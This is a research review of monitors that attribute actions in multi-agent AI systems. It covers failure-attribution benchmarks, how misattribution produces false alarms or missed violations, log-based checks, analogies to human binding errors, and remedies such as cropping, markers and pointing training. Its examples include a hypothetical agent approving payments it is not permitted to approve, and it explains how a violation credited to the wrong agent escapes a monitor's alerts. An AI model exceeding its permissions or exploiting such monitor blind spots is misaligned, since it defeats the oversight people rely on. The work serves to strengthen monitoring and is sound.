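When several agents work together, the agent to blame for a failure may not be the one that acted. Suppose agent B tells agent A that the Invoices folder is a duplicate, and A deletes it. A judge could be right to blame B for the loss, but a monitor that reports that B deleted the folder is wrong.

Most research on multi-agent records is about blame for failures, which it calls failure attribution. The 2025 benchmark *Who&When* contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People labelled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the mistake that caused the failure. Its successor, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the developers of *Who&When Pro* inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. They therefore knew which step had caused each failure.

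Judges usually name the right agent more often than the right step. The table gives percentages from three papers. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-4o. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combined an existing method, CORRECT, with a filter that removes irrelevant parts of the record. *BLADE* (2026) introduced its own method and averaged the results over five sets of runs. The papers used different test sets, so the rows are not directly comparable. The last column is the difference between the other two.

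| Judge | Right agent | Right step | Right agent but wrong step, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 6.9 | 52.9 |
| CORRECT with the filter | 72.3 | 50.0 | 22.3 |
| *BLADE* | 66.8 | 57.6 | 9.2 |

GPT-4o found the right step in only 6.9 per cent of runs, so it got both the agent and the step right in at most 6.9 per cent. When it named the right agent, it therefore pointed to the wrong step at least 88 per cent of the time. The right agent is also easier to guess by chance. In one group of 578 runs, the average run had 3 agents and about 13 turns, so a random guess would name the right agent about a third of the time and the right step roughly one time in ten.

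Newer models are better at finding the step. According to *DeFA* (2026), when GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max went through each record one step at a time, they named the right agent in 66 to 75 per cent of the text runs in *Who&When Pro* and the right step in 66 to 72 per cent.

None of these scores measures how often a judge confuses two agents' actions, because the records usually state who took each step. *CoLFA* (2026) has a model choose the decisive step and then takes the agent's name from the record. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also derives the agent from the step. With this procedure, a judge blames the wrong agent by choosing the wrong step, not by crediting one agent's action to another.

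People can also reasonably disagree about blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible causes, and that low scores are partly due to benchmarks that accept only one. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a judge looked for the early root cause of a failure, while the labels marked the later point at which the agent gave up. When the researchers explained this convention to another judge, its accuracy roughly doubled. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, weaker judges made a different mistake and blamed faulty tasks for failures that the agent had caused. A judge could make either mistake while correctly identifying which agent took each action.

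High scores can also mislead. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of a text-game agent from *Who&When Pro*. A simple classifier that read each step's reasoning on its own found the inserted error in every run, while GPT-4.1 found it in 59 per cent. The classifier could not compare steps, so it must have relied on wording that gave the error away. In all but one run, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the error.

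Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100 per cent, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the runs, lost at most 9 points. The clue therefore mainly affects judges trained on the benchmark, and probably does not explain the scores of other judges.

The same audit shows how a scoring rule can reward false accusations. In the benchmark Aegis, a judge must name every agent that made a mistake. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7 per cent of 600 conversations. On a measure that gives partial credit, it scored 50.0 per cent, but a program that accused every agent in every conversation scored 49.2 per cent, even though it named exactly the right set only 1.5 per cent of the time. A developer who relied on the partial-credit measure could choose a monitor that routinely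 accuses innocent agents.

### What a 1 per cent error rate would do

Two invented examples show how much a low rate of misattribution could matter. In the first, a monitor writes a report that credits 50 actions to agents, and each attribution has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the report contains at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

To keep the share of reports containing an error below 5 per cent, the monitor could be wrong only about once in a thousand attributions. This assumes that errors are independent, but a monitor that confuses two agents once may go on confusing them. If all the errors fell in the same few reports, as few as 1 per cent of reports would contain any, but every attribution in those reports would be wrong.

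In the second example, two agents share each of 1,000 sessions, and only agent A may approve payments. Each session contains 20 approvals, for a total of 20,000. Agent B made 10 of them, in violation of the rule, and the monitor catches 9. It also credits 1 per cent of A's approvals to B, which produces about 200 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is then

9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 4.3%

A monitor that caught all 10 violations would raise the share of alerts that are real only to 4.8 per cent. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could misattribute only about one approval in 2,200. If the 200 or so false alarms came from independent errors, about 18 per cent of the sessions would contain at least one, so reviewers would have to look at some 180 sessions. If they came instead from the monitor mixing up the agents throughout a few sessions, reviewers could dismiss them much faster.

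The 1 per cent rate is an assumption. After a correction for guessing, the rate was about 6 per cent for one of the best open models on film clips and below 1 per cent for GPT-5.2-chat on meeting transcripts. Neither task is much like watching agents approve payments, and a monitor that reads clearly labelled records could do far better than either model.

### Can logs identify the agent?

A monitor may not need to know who acted if the software records a separate identity for each agent and the monitor can point to the exact log entry. The monitor can flag the event, and a program can look up the actor in the log. In the payments example, the log would show that A made the 200 approvals the monitor had credited to B, and the program could cancel those alerts before anyone saw them.

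But the program has to consult the log before the monitor decides whether anything is wrong. If B approves a payment and the monitor credits the approval to A, it looks legitimate, so the monitor raises no alert and nobody checks the log. Looking up the actor only after an alert removes false alarms but doesn't catch violations the monitor missed. For rules about who may do what, the program should check every relevant action against the log, not just the ones the monitor flags.

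A log may also show which agent acted but not what it acted on. An entry might record that A clicked at a certain point on the screen, but not which folder or account was there. The monitor then has to match the click to the right object in a screenshot. When Lù and colleagues gave a judge the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, it reached only 57.7 per cent balanced accuracy, where 50 is chance. The log alone therefore often left out information the judge needed, although this test was about judging success, not attributing actions.

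More complete logs can help identify which agent caused a failure. Many failure-attribution benchmarks record only what each agent wrote, not the instructions and context it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that adding this information improved attribution accuracy by up to 76.5 per cent. On the shared desktop, it could show that A deleted the Invoices folder because B had called it a duplicate.

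Some monitors have no log of the agent's actions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a judge that receives only the instruction and a video made from one screenshot per step. They left out the agents' actions and reasoning so that the judge could grade any agent, whatever its log format. It judged success correctly 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.0 per cent for GPT-5.2. This suggests that a judge often does not need a log when there is only one agent and the only question is whether it succeeded.

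The same design could make attribution harder with two agents on the screen. To save memory, the judge discards large uniform areas of each image and any patch that has barely changed since the last version it kept. If a title bar showed an agent's name throughout the video, the judge might keep the name only from the first frame and then have to connect it to an action many frames later. Song and colleagues did not test this, since their judge only had to decide whether the task succeeded and where it went wrong.

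Shared accounts cause a similar problem even when the log is complete. If both agents sign in as "finance-team", the log shows that finance-team approved the payment, whichever agent did it. A separate session number or machine address for each agent would identify which one acted. Without one, the monitor has to infer the agent from indirect clues, such as whose instructions mentioned the payment. This inference is most likely to fail when an agent has acted outside its role.

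## Do the human findings predict when a monitor will fail?

The human findings only partly predict when a monitor will fail. Like people, models make more mistakes when objects share features or resemble each other, and when they give an object the wrong property, it tends to come from a neighbouring object. But more frames and longer reasoning do not reliably help models, and the model studies above did not test whether shared events, divided attention or confidence affect misbinding. Those studies used general-purpose models, mostly from 2024 to 2026, rather than deployed monitors. They suggest where a monitor might fail, but not how often.

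### Condition by condition

The last column of the table summarizes the evidence on models. "Untested" means that none of the model studies above varied the condition, though other studies may have.

| Condition | People | Models | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Treisman and Gelade found that search slowed when other letters shared the target's colour or shape. | Campbell and colleagues found more errors in descriptions of scenes with more shared features. | Supported |
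| Nearness | Henderson found that errors between neighbouring letters stopped when the letters were far enough apart. | Xu and colleagues traced 81% of misbindings to an adjacent object, against about 60% by chance. | Supported for order, untested for distance |
| Number of entities | Each extra letter added up to 60 milliseconds to the search for a green T. | Accuracy fell with more objects in 2024 models, but Wick found 98% accuracy with 32 letters in two newer ones. | Supported in older models |
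| Similarity of the entities | Taylor and colleagues found that students confused speakers of the same race more often. | Savietto and colleagues found more search errors when a distractor's code resembled the target's. | Supported for search |
| Same event | Kersten and colleagues found 6 points more false recognition when the person and the action came from the same event. | None | Untested |
| Divided attention | Henderson and McClelland found illusory conjunctions when people also reported digits, but not when they ignored the digits. | None | Untested |
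| Viewing time | Researchers have typically found errors between distant objects only with brief displays. | Faure and colleagues found that extra frames stopped helping after 8 to 16. | Contradicted in some models |
| Confidence | After one viewing, young adults were absolutely sure of 18% of correct pairings and 15% of wrong ones. | None | Untested |

Most of the support is indirect. Campbell and Savietto counted errors of every kind, so some of the errors linked to shared features and similarity may not be misbinding.

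Similarity does not always reduce accuracy, either. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of small open models on text problems containing distractors. Replacing dissimilar distractors with similar ones cut accuracy from 52 to 21 per cent on analogies and from 88 to 80 per cent in maths, but raised it from 94 to 98 per cent on a third task. The effect of the number of distractors also depended on the model. Increasing it from one to 50 cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in maths from 74.5 to 44 per cent, but Qwen3-14B's only from 92.5 to 91 per cent.

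Crowded scenes make it harder for video models to find the right person. In one experiment, Faure and colleagues removed the coloured boxes and identified people by position, as in "second person from the left". Models' scores on the questions about conversations then fell by 1 to 4 points in scenes with two people and by 8 to 13 points in scenes with four.

Viewing time has no exact counterpart in a model, but the number of frames may be a rough one. On questions about what one of two people was doing, Qwen3.5-4B scored 25 points higher with eight frames than with one, while InternVL3.5-8B barely improved. Unlike a longer look at an unchanging display, however, extra frames can add new information.

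Longer reasoning about the same images is a closer match, and its effects are mixed. When Faure and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, accuracy on the questions about two people rose by 3 points in Qwen3.5-4B and fell by 2 in Qwen3.5-27B. With only 250 questions, neither change is strong evidence of an effect. But on the questions about conversations, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 76 to 61 per cent, and to 40 per cent when it was asked to plan first.

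People also take longer over a cluttered display, but models may not. According to *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), visual distractors made reasoning models less accurate without making their reasoning much longer. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor will reason longer about a crowded screen.

There is one hint that confidence could be more useful in models than in people. The stricter threshold for "yes" helped InternVL3.5-8B match sentences to pictures because the strength of its preference contained information that its yes-or-no answers did not. It is unknown whether the same is true of a monitor that names the wrong agent.

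### Do the errors have a common cause?

Campbell and colleagues argue that the same principles limit people and models. They say shared codes cause interference in both, but people can avoid it by attending to one object at a time. A model that processes the whole picture together should therefore make the same errors as a person who only has time for a glance. For example, people can count four to six objects at a glance, and the models counted accurately up to about five.

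The best evidence for this view is a prediction that later research supported. In 2024, Campbell and colleagues inferred that models must use shared codes, because joint codes would not interfere with each other. They had no access to the internal numbers of the commercial models they tested, but in 2026 Haputhanthri and colleagues and Savietto and colleagues found shared codes in open models.

Separating the objects also helped, as the interference account predicts. When Campbell and colleagues showed GPT-4v three pairs of objects, it reported all their features correctly 85 per cent of the time with the pairs in one image and every time with each pair in its own image. Gemini Ultra 1.5 gained little or nothing from the separation on most of the tasks in that experiment.

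Models can also learn to work through objects one at a time. Molmo-7B is an open model whose developers trained it to write the coordinates of each object before answering. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its attention moved from object to object in step with the coordinates, although nobody had trained the attention directly. When they replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates.

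They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to search for a coloured letter, either by answering directly or by pointing to every object first. Both versions were nearly perfect on scenes with one target, but only the pointing version did well on scenes with more targets than those in training. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors. The search task doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because every scene with extra targets contained the letter, so a wrong answer there meant that the model had missed the letter rather than wrongly combined features of different objects. The pointing version also learned to write each object's colour and shape, which may have helped as much as attending to the objects in turn.

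In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) tried to predict model errors from human behaviour. People and four models picked the odd one out among geometric figures. The longer people took on a type of figure, the less accurate the models were (a correlation of −0.73 across 37 types). When the task was to judge whether a rotated letter was also mirrored, the correlation was −0.88. Budny and colleagues infer that models lack the step-by-step visual processing that people use on harder items.

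General difficulty could explain much of this. Hard problems take people longer for many reasons, and the models' accuracy on the geometric figures correlated just as strongly with human accuracy (0.75). Neither task required matching features to their owners. In a counting task from the same study, giving overlapping shapes different colours helped the models count them but did not clearly help people.

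The resemblance also varies between models. Burden and colleagues gave 90 people and several models the same search tasks, but limited how long the people could look. GPT-4o had much the same strengths and weaknesses as people. Like them, it found a sphere lit from below more easily than one lit from above (73 against 55 per cent). Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B resembled people less. A rule derived from human errors might therefore predict one monitor's failures but mislead the developer of another.

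Models are likely to differ from people, because they have no centre of gaze and no mask cuts short their processing of a screenshot. Chodavarapu points out that models process all patches in parallel, with no separate step that selects a location, and so may make the same binding errors as people. That argument gives no reason to expect the errors in the same conditions.

Many of the human findings also concern memory, which matters less when a monitor has the whole record in its input. These findings may apply better to a monitor that reads a long record in parts and writes its report from its own notes.

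### Which human finding fits best?

Divided attention fits the model errors worst. People usually mix up distant objects only when they see them briefly while doing a second task, but models misbind even when they have one simple question to answer and no time limit. Crowding, where people mix up objects that are close together, is a better match because it happens without a brief display or a second task.

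Older neural networks showed something like crowding. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) trained networks to recognise single objects and then added other objects beside them. Accuracy fell as these neighbours got closer or more numerous, and it also depended on how similar they were to the target. Merging information from adjacent areas early in the network made the problem worse. However, these networks failed to recognise objects, which is a different error from giving one object another's colour. *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) warns in its title against taking the resemblance too far.

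Swap errors in working memory offer another explanation. According to *Setting up for failure* (2025), most of the evidence suggests that people store the items correctly but select the wrong one when cued. They do this more often when the two items are similar in the feature used as the cue. If the cue is a direction, for instance, people should confuse items whose directions are close. But *A flexible Bayesian non-parametric mixture model reveals multiple dependencies of swap errors* (2025) suggests that some swaps may arise when people first store the items.

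Selecting the wrong item would be consistent with the position indices that Assouel and colleagues found inside models. A model that uses the wrong index will report another object's features, even if it registered every object correctly.

This explanation fits the neighbour effect in InstaBind-Lite as well as crowding does, because a model that miscounts the cars in a row can also name a neighbour's colour. The effect should depend on the distance between the cars only if crowding causes it, but Xu and colleagues did not measure that distance.

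The explanations call for different remedies. If crowding causes the errors, more space between windows should help, and higher resolution might too. If the monitor selects the wrong agent, clearer names or markers should help even if the windows don't move. Giving the monitor fewer tasks at once would help only if something like divided attention is involved.

### Predictions for monitors

The human findings and the model evidence together suggest six predictions about a monitor that reviews screenshots of several AI agents working on a shared desktop and has no log that names them.

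1. The monitor will credit more actions to the wrong agent when two similar windows are side by side than when two dissimilar windows are far apart. If crowding is the cause, moving similar windows apart should be enough to reduce the errors.
2. It will confuse "Agent 17" with "Agent 71" more often than with "Maple", wherever their windows are. Selecting the wrong agent would explain this, but crowding between windows would not.
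3. Errors will increase with the number of agents, especially if the additional agents resemble the one in question. Strong models may show no increase until there are many agents.
4. A wrongly credited action will go to an agent involved in the same episode more often than to an equally active agent from another part of the record. The monitor will be about as confident in these errors as in its correct attributions.
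5. Asking the monitor to summarise the session at the same time will increase errors between distant windows. If divided attention plays no part, the extra task should make little difference.
6. More screenshots will help until they show the action clearly. Beyond that point, neither more screenshots nor longer reasoning will reliably reduce errors.

The predictions about windows, names and the number of agents are based on evidence from both people and models. The predictions about shared episodes and the extra task are based only on evidence from people, so they are the hardest test of the analogy. The prediction about screenshots comes mainly from work on video models.

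### How to test them

Three existing benchmarks contain parts of such a test. ActionLens, by Faure and colleagues, has trap options and human answers. *ROLECUE* varies who is acting, and *HEAR Who Said What* changes only the speaker's voice. None of them uses AI agents or windows, or varies only the distance between two parties.

Researchers could do this with a scripted desktop. In one version of a session, agent A deletes the Invoices folder and agent B reads it. In the other, the agents swap actions and nothing else changes. Researchers then ask the monitor what agent A did to the folder, with five possible answers: deleted it, read it, renamed it, copied it, or the record does not show which.

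In the first version, "delete" is correct and "read" is the trap option, and in the second these are reversed. If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, a monitor gains little by favouring "delete" whatever the record shows. Nobody renames or copies the folder, so researchers can correct for guessing as with ActionLens, by subtracting half the total number of "rename" and "copy" answers from the number of trap answers. This correction works only if the false options are plausible, so each action should serve equally often as the right answer, the trap and an action that never happened. Researchers should also ask the monitor about agent B in a separate run, to help distinguish swapped actions from lost ownership.

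The same script can produce every condition. Researchers would test distance by moving the windows apart without changing their size and titles or the resolution, and test similarity by changing the titles and colours without moving the windows. Asking about an agent by name in one run and by window position in another would help distinguish crowding from selection. The monitor is probably selecting the wrong agent if it confuses agents with similar names when asked by name, and agents in adjacent windows when asked by position.

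To test the prediction about shared episodes, researchers need a record with at least two episodes involving different pairs of agents, all equally active. To test the prediction about confidence, they should have the monitor state a probability with each answer, so that they can compare the probabilities it gives for misattributions and correct answers.

One confusing layout can cause several errors, so questions about the same recording are not independent evidence. In ActionLens, resampling whole films gave margins of error 1.3 to 2.5 times as wide as treating every question as independent did, so 1,000 questions provided as much information as 160 to 600 independent ones. Researchers should resample whole recordings, keep the two versions of a session together, and favour more recordings over more questions about each.

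The number of recordings depends on how rare the errors are. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each condition needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent recordings, with one question each. If the monitor chooses the trap 10 per cent of the time with adjacent windows and 5 per cent with distant ones, this comes to about 430. For rates of 2 and 1 per cent, it is about 2,300. Using the same script in both conditions could reduce these numbers, while the correction for guessing would increase them. A test with a few dozen sessions could reveal a serious weakness in a poor monitor, but would say little about a good one.

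Two groups of people should answer the same questions as the monitor. The first group could pause and go back through the screenshots, as a monitor can, and at least two people would answer each question to expose unclear recordings. The second group would watch once and answer from memory. If the monitor's errors match the second group's more closely, the research on witnesses is a better guide to monitors than the differences between witnesses and monitors suggest. Timing the first group's answers would also show whether human response times predict misattribution, and not just general difficulty.

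## Which remedies reduce misbinding?

Researchers have not found a remedy that reduces misbinding in every model. Cropping a picture to the object in question more than halved the misbinding rate in one weak model but slightly raised it in the strongest ones. Marking a person with a coloured box produced modest gains in five video models, and training one speech model on recordings with swapped voices produced large gains. This evidence comes from general-purpose models tested between 2024 and 2026, not monitors in use. Most of the studies measured accuracy, which also rises when a model makes fewer mistakes of other kinds.

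### Isolating the target

The simplest way to stop a model from giving an object its neighbour's colour is to crop the neighbour out of the image. Xu and colleagues repeated the 4,261 colour questions in InstaBind-Lite with each photograph cropped around the target. The close crop left a margin of 15 per cent of the target's width and height, and the wider crop left 50 per cent. A phrase like "the third car from the left" doesn't identify the target in a cropped image, so they asked for the colour of the object shown in the close crop and of the object nearest the centre in the wider one.

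| Model | Misbinding, full picture | Misbinding, close crop | Misbinding, wider crop | Correct, full picture | Correct, close crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.3 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 47.9 | 68.1 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 62.2 | 71.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 64.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.6 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.6 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
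| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.2 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

Cropping clearly reduced misbinding in the three models that had misbound most. InternVL3 hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-VL improved clearly only with the wider crop. Gemini's misbinding increased slightly, and the increase persisted when Xu and colleagues resampled the photographs. They suggest that cropping may remove useful context or change the picture's scale in a way that hurts the commercial models.

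After cropping, all seven models still gave a neighbour's colour on 9 to 16 per cent of the questions, even though a close crop shows at most a fragment of a neighbour at the edge. Most of these answers must be misread colours that happened to match an object outside the crop. If such chance matches are about as common with the full pictures, Gemini's 7.2 per cent may contain very little real misbinding, and the 19-point drop in LLaVA-1.5 may be a better guide to how often it misbinds than the original 34 per cent.

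Cropping removed the competing objects and also meant the model no longer had to find the right one, so it is unclear which change helped the weaker models. To separate the two effects, researchers could leave the picture whole, outline the target and ask for the colour of the outlined object.

Campbell and colleagues tested the effect of separating objects without removing any. They gave four models from 2024 200 puzzles, each with three pairs of coloured shapes. The model had to choose which of two pairs matched the first in how its shapes were related, such as having the same shape but different colours. The pairs appeared either together in one image or in three separate images, one after another. Separating them raised GPT-4v's accuracy from 91 to 99 per cent. Gemini Ultra 1.5's accuracy rose from 56 to 60 per cent, which is within the margin of error, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5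 were almost perfect either way. When the models only had to say how the two shapes in a pair were related, all four did 5 to 11 points better with separate images.

Both methods require the target's location before the model processes the image. That is hard to get in a street scene but easy on a desktop, where the operating system tracks the edges of every window and could save each window as a separate image. The monitor would then have more images to process, and it could fail to follow actions that involve two windows, such as dragging a file from agent A's window to agent B's.

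### Listing the entities first

A developer who can't crop the picture can ask the model to list everything in it before answering. Xu and colleagues tested this on all 9,580 questions by having five open models name the objects in each row from left to right, with their colours, before answering each question. The table gives changes in percentage points, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

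| Model | Misbinding | Correct answers | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | −4.4 | +1.5 | +2.8 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | −3.5 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.9 | −2.7 | +3.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.3 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +1.2 | −22.6 | +21.4 |

Listing reduced InternVL3's misbinding from 14.0 to 9.7 per cent, but an increase in other errors offset about two-thirds of that reduction. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 54 to 32 per cent, almost entirely because it gave more answers that matched nothing in the row. It may have been unable to follow the longer instructions.

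The model can still misbind while it writes the list. If it lists the red car as white, the answer will repeat the mistake. But a written list is easy to check against other records, such as a log of which agent opened which window. Xu and colleagues did not try listing on the two commercial models, which are closer to what a developer would use as a monitor.

### Marking the target

Visual markers, such as boxes, numbers or colours drawn on the image, keep the whole scene in view. Faure and colleagues compared three ways of telling a model which person a question is about: a coloured box that followed the person through the clip, a description of where the person stood halfway through the clip (such as "second person from the left"), and the coordinates of the person's box at that halfway point, written as numbers in the text. Five models answered the 2,000 questions about what one of two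 people was doing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Box | Description | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.7 | 62.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.0 | 59.5 | 51.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.5 | 59.8 | 49.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.7 | 52.7 | 39.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 47.9 | 46.8 | 38.1 |

Overall, boxes worked best for every model and coordinates worst. The comparison favours boxes because they show where the person is in every frame, while coordinates and descriptions give a position at one moment, and the model must track the person from there. The advantage of boxes is less consistent on questions about two people. On the questions about conversations, Qwen3.5-27B did best with coordinates (79.6 per cent, against 77.3 with boxes and 73.0 with descriptions).

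On the conversation questions, boxes had a much larger advantage over descriptions in scenes with four people than in scenes with two. A description such as "second from the left" is harder to apply when there are more people to count, and people may change places.

Faure and colleagues report only accuracy for this comparison, not how often the models chose the other person's action. The boxes may therefore have reduced misattribution or helped the models see the action.

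A box also encloses some background and perhaps part of a neighbour. Tinting the target itself avoids this, and it worked better in a study of robots, *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025). In the harder of its test settings, the robots' success rate was 28 to 36 percentage points higher with a tinted target than with a boxed one, and 35 to 40 points higher than with numbered markers. These figures do not measure misbinding, because a robot can fail by gripping badly as well as by picking the wrong object.

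Any marker that follows a person depends on a reliable tracker. If a box labelled A slides onto person B, even a model that reads the scene perfectly will attribute the action to the wrong person. Faure and colleagues first used their own tracker, which drifted between people standing close together. When they reviewed a sample of questions about changing actions, they found more than half unanswerable. They fixed this by using the identities that human annotators had recorded for the films, which a monitor of live video would not have. For windows on a desktop, the operating system can supply the positions, so the monitor needs no visual tracker.

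### Pointing to one object at a time

The remedies so far change the picture or the prompt, but Haputhanthri and colleagues trained the model itself to work through a scene object by object. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the search task using 2,000 generated scenes of 50 coloured letters. The model learned to write each letter's horizontal and vertical position, then its shape and colour, and to answer only after going through the letters.

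They also trained two versions to count objects, one by pointing and one by answering at once. Both trained on scenes with no more than 10 objects and were tested on scenes with 11 to 15. On these larger counts, accuracy fell to zero per cent for the version that answered at once, while the pointing version still did well. After training on about 21,700 photographs of real scenes, the pointing version also did better on photographs, but both versions struggled with them, even for numbers they had seen in training.

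Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether writing down every object's shape and colour helps by itself, without any pointing. They trained other versions of the model for counting, including one that wrote dots in place of the coordinates but still described each object, and another that gave the description before the coordinates. Neither did as well as the version that gave the position first, which suggests that stating a location helps the model read the features there. The pattern was much the same in Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

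Prompting was no substitute for training. When they asked the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to count by pointing in the same format, it did extremely badly.

Pointing is slow because a model can have to write 50 entries for a scene with 50 letters before it answers. It also requires training examples with known positions. Haputhanthri and colleagues generated theirs with a program and doubt that this would be feasible for a broad range of tasks. They suggest looking for a way to teach pointing by reinforcement learning. A monitor for shared desktops might be an easier case, since a script can generate any number of screens with known positions for every window and button.

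Like the search task, the counting task does not isolate misbinding, because a model can miscount by skipping an object or counting it twice. Pointing has not yet been shown to reduce misbinding itself. InstaBind-Lite's colour questions would be a good test.

### More frames and longer reasoning

Two easy remedies, giving a model more frames and asking it to think for longer, do not reliably reduce misbinding. In tests by Faure and colleagues, accuracy levelled off at 8 to 16 frames, and doubling from 32 to 64 brought essentially no gain in any of the three models.

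Most of those clips lasted five seconds, however, so eight frames means one about every 0.6 seconds, and 16 means one about every 0.3 seconds. Many records of computer use contain only one screenshot per step, and several seconds may pass between steps. A monitor working from such a record could still benefit from more images, especially if an action begins and ends between two screenshots.

Faure and colleagues also compared direct answers with two reasoning prompts on 1,194 questions from all five of their tests. One prompt asked the model to reason step by step, and the other asked it to make a plan first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

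| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 65.9 | 62.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.4 | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 51.8 | 53.1 | 53.5 |

Despite its small gain, InternVL3.5-4B scored lower on questions about what one of two people was doing, falling from 60.4 per cent to 59.6 with step-by-step reasoning and to 52.4 with a plan. Reasoning in words may not help if the model has already linked the action to the wrong person, because it then reasons from a false premise. Answers were limited to 512 tokens (pieces of words), far fewer than current reasoning models often use, so these results may not apply to them.

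### Training on tempting wrong answers

Another approach is to train a model on the kind of mistake it tends to make. In hard-negative fine-tuning, each training question comes with wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. Chodavarapu tested this on three older open models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2, using 1,996 training questions about positions, colours, counts and the relations between parts and wholes. For colour questions, one of the two wrong answers was a trap option, the colour of another object in the picture.

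The training minimises a total penalty, or loss, with three parts:

loss = −*s*⁺ + 0.5 × contrast + 0.3 × ranking

Here *s*⁺ is the model's score for the right answer, which rises with the probability the model assigns to that answer. The contrast term penalises the model unless *s*⁺ exceeds the score of each wrong answer by at least 0.5. The ranking term rewards it for favouring the right answer over both wrong ones together.

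Training did not improve LLaVA-1.5's answers about colour. It got 73.3 per cent right before training and 72.4 per cent after, a difference of about one question in 105. Idefics2's overall score barely changed, while LLaVA-NeXT's rose by 7 points, mainly from better answers about positions and counts.

The models got better at judging positions on CV-Bench, an independent benchmark. Chodavarapu also trained versions of each model on only some of the question types to find out which types mattered. The table gives the percentage of position questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 50.

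| Model | Before training | All question types | Positions only | Everything except positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6 | 60.8 | 64.5 | 57.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8 | 85.9 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 66.1 |

Training on positions transferred to new pictures, but training on colours, counts and parts did little for positions. Training also transferred between position words. LLaVA-NeXT made about two-thirds of the possible gain on "above" and "below" after training only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right". Developers will therefore probably need to train a monitor on questions about who did what, because training on coloured objects may not carry over.

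The hard negatives may not have mattered. When Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-1.5 on the right answers alone, without the contrast and ranking terms that penalise wrong ones, the model scored 51.3 per cent on the original benchmark, compared with 51.5 per cent for the full method. This was a single run with one model, but it suggests that the gains came from training on right answers.

The training also made LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" too often. On the hardest questions in POPE, half of which should be answered "no", its share of "yes" answers rose from 43 to 62 per cent. A monitor with this bias would more often say that agent B had deleted a folder when it had not. A developer who tested only questions about real violations, where the correct answer is "yes", would see an improvement.

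### Training on swapped voices

Lee and colleagues had more success with speech. They used voice cloning to make altered copies of about 5,200 recordings of real conversations, like the copies in their test, so a model could no longer rely on who was likely to say what. This produced about 20,000 recordings and 60,000 questions.

They used these to train Qwen3-Omni-30B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. The model first wrote a transcript with speaker labels and then answered from it. It earned rewards for the right answer and for a transcript with a low cpWER, the right number of speakers, and turns in the right order.

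After training, the model answered questions about which remarks came from the same person correctly for both the original and the altered clip in 71 per cent of pairs, up from 9 per cent. The best model without this training, Gemini-3.1-Pro, reached 48 per cent. The test clips came from a different voice generator than the training clips, so the model cannot have succeeded just by recognising one generator's quirks.

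The gains extended to three tasks the model was not trained on. In the first, it had to recall the preferences of whoever was asking. The second used dialogues from an English exam in China. The third was a game in which players describe a secret word, but one player, the spy, has a different word. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Before training | Trained without swapped voices | Trained with swapped voices | Guessing |
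|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences of the person asking | 61.3 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 50.0 |
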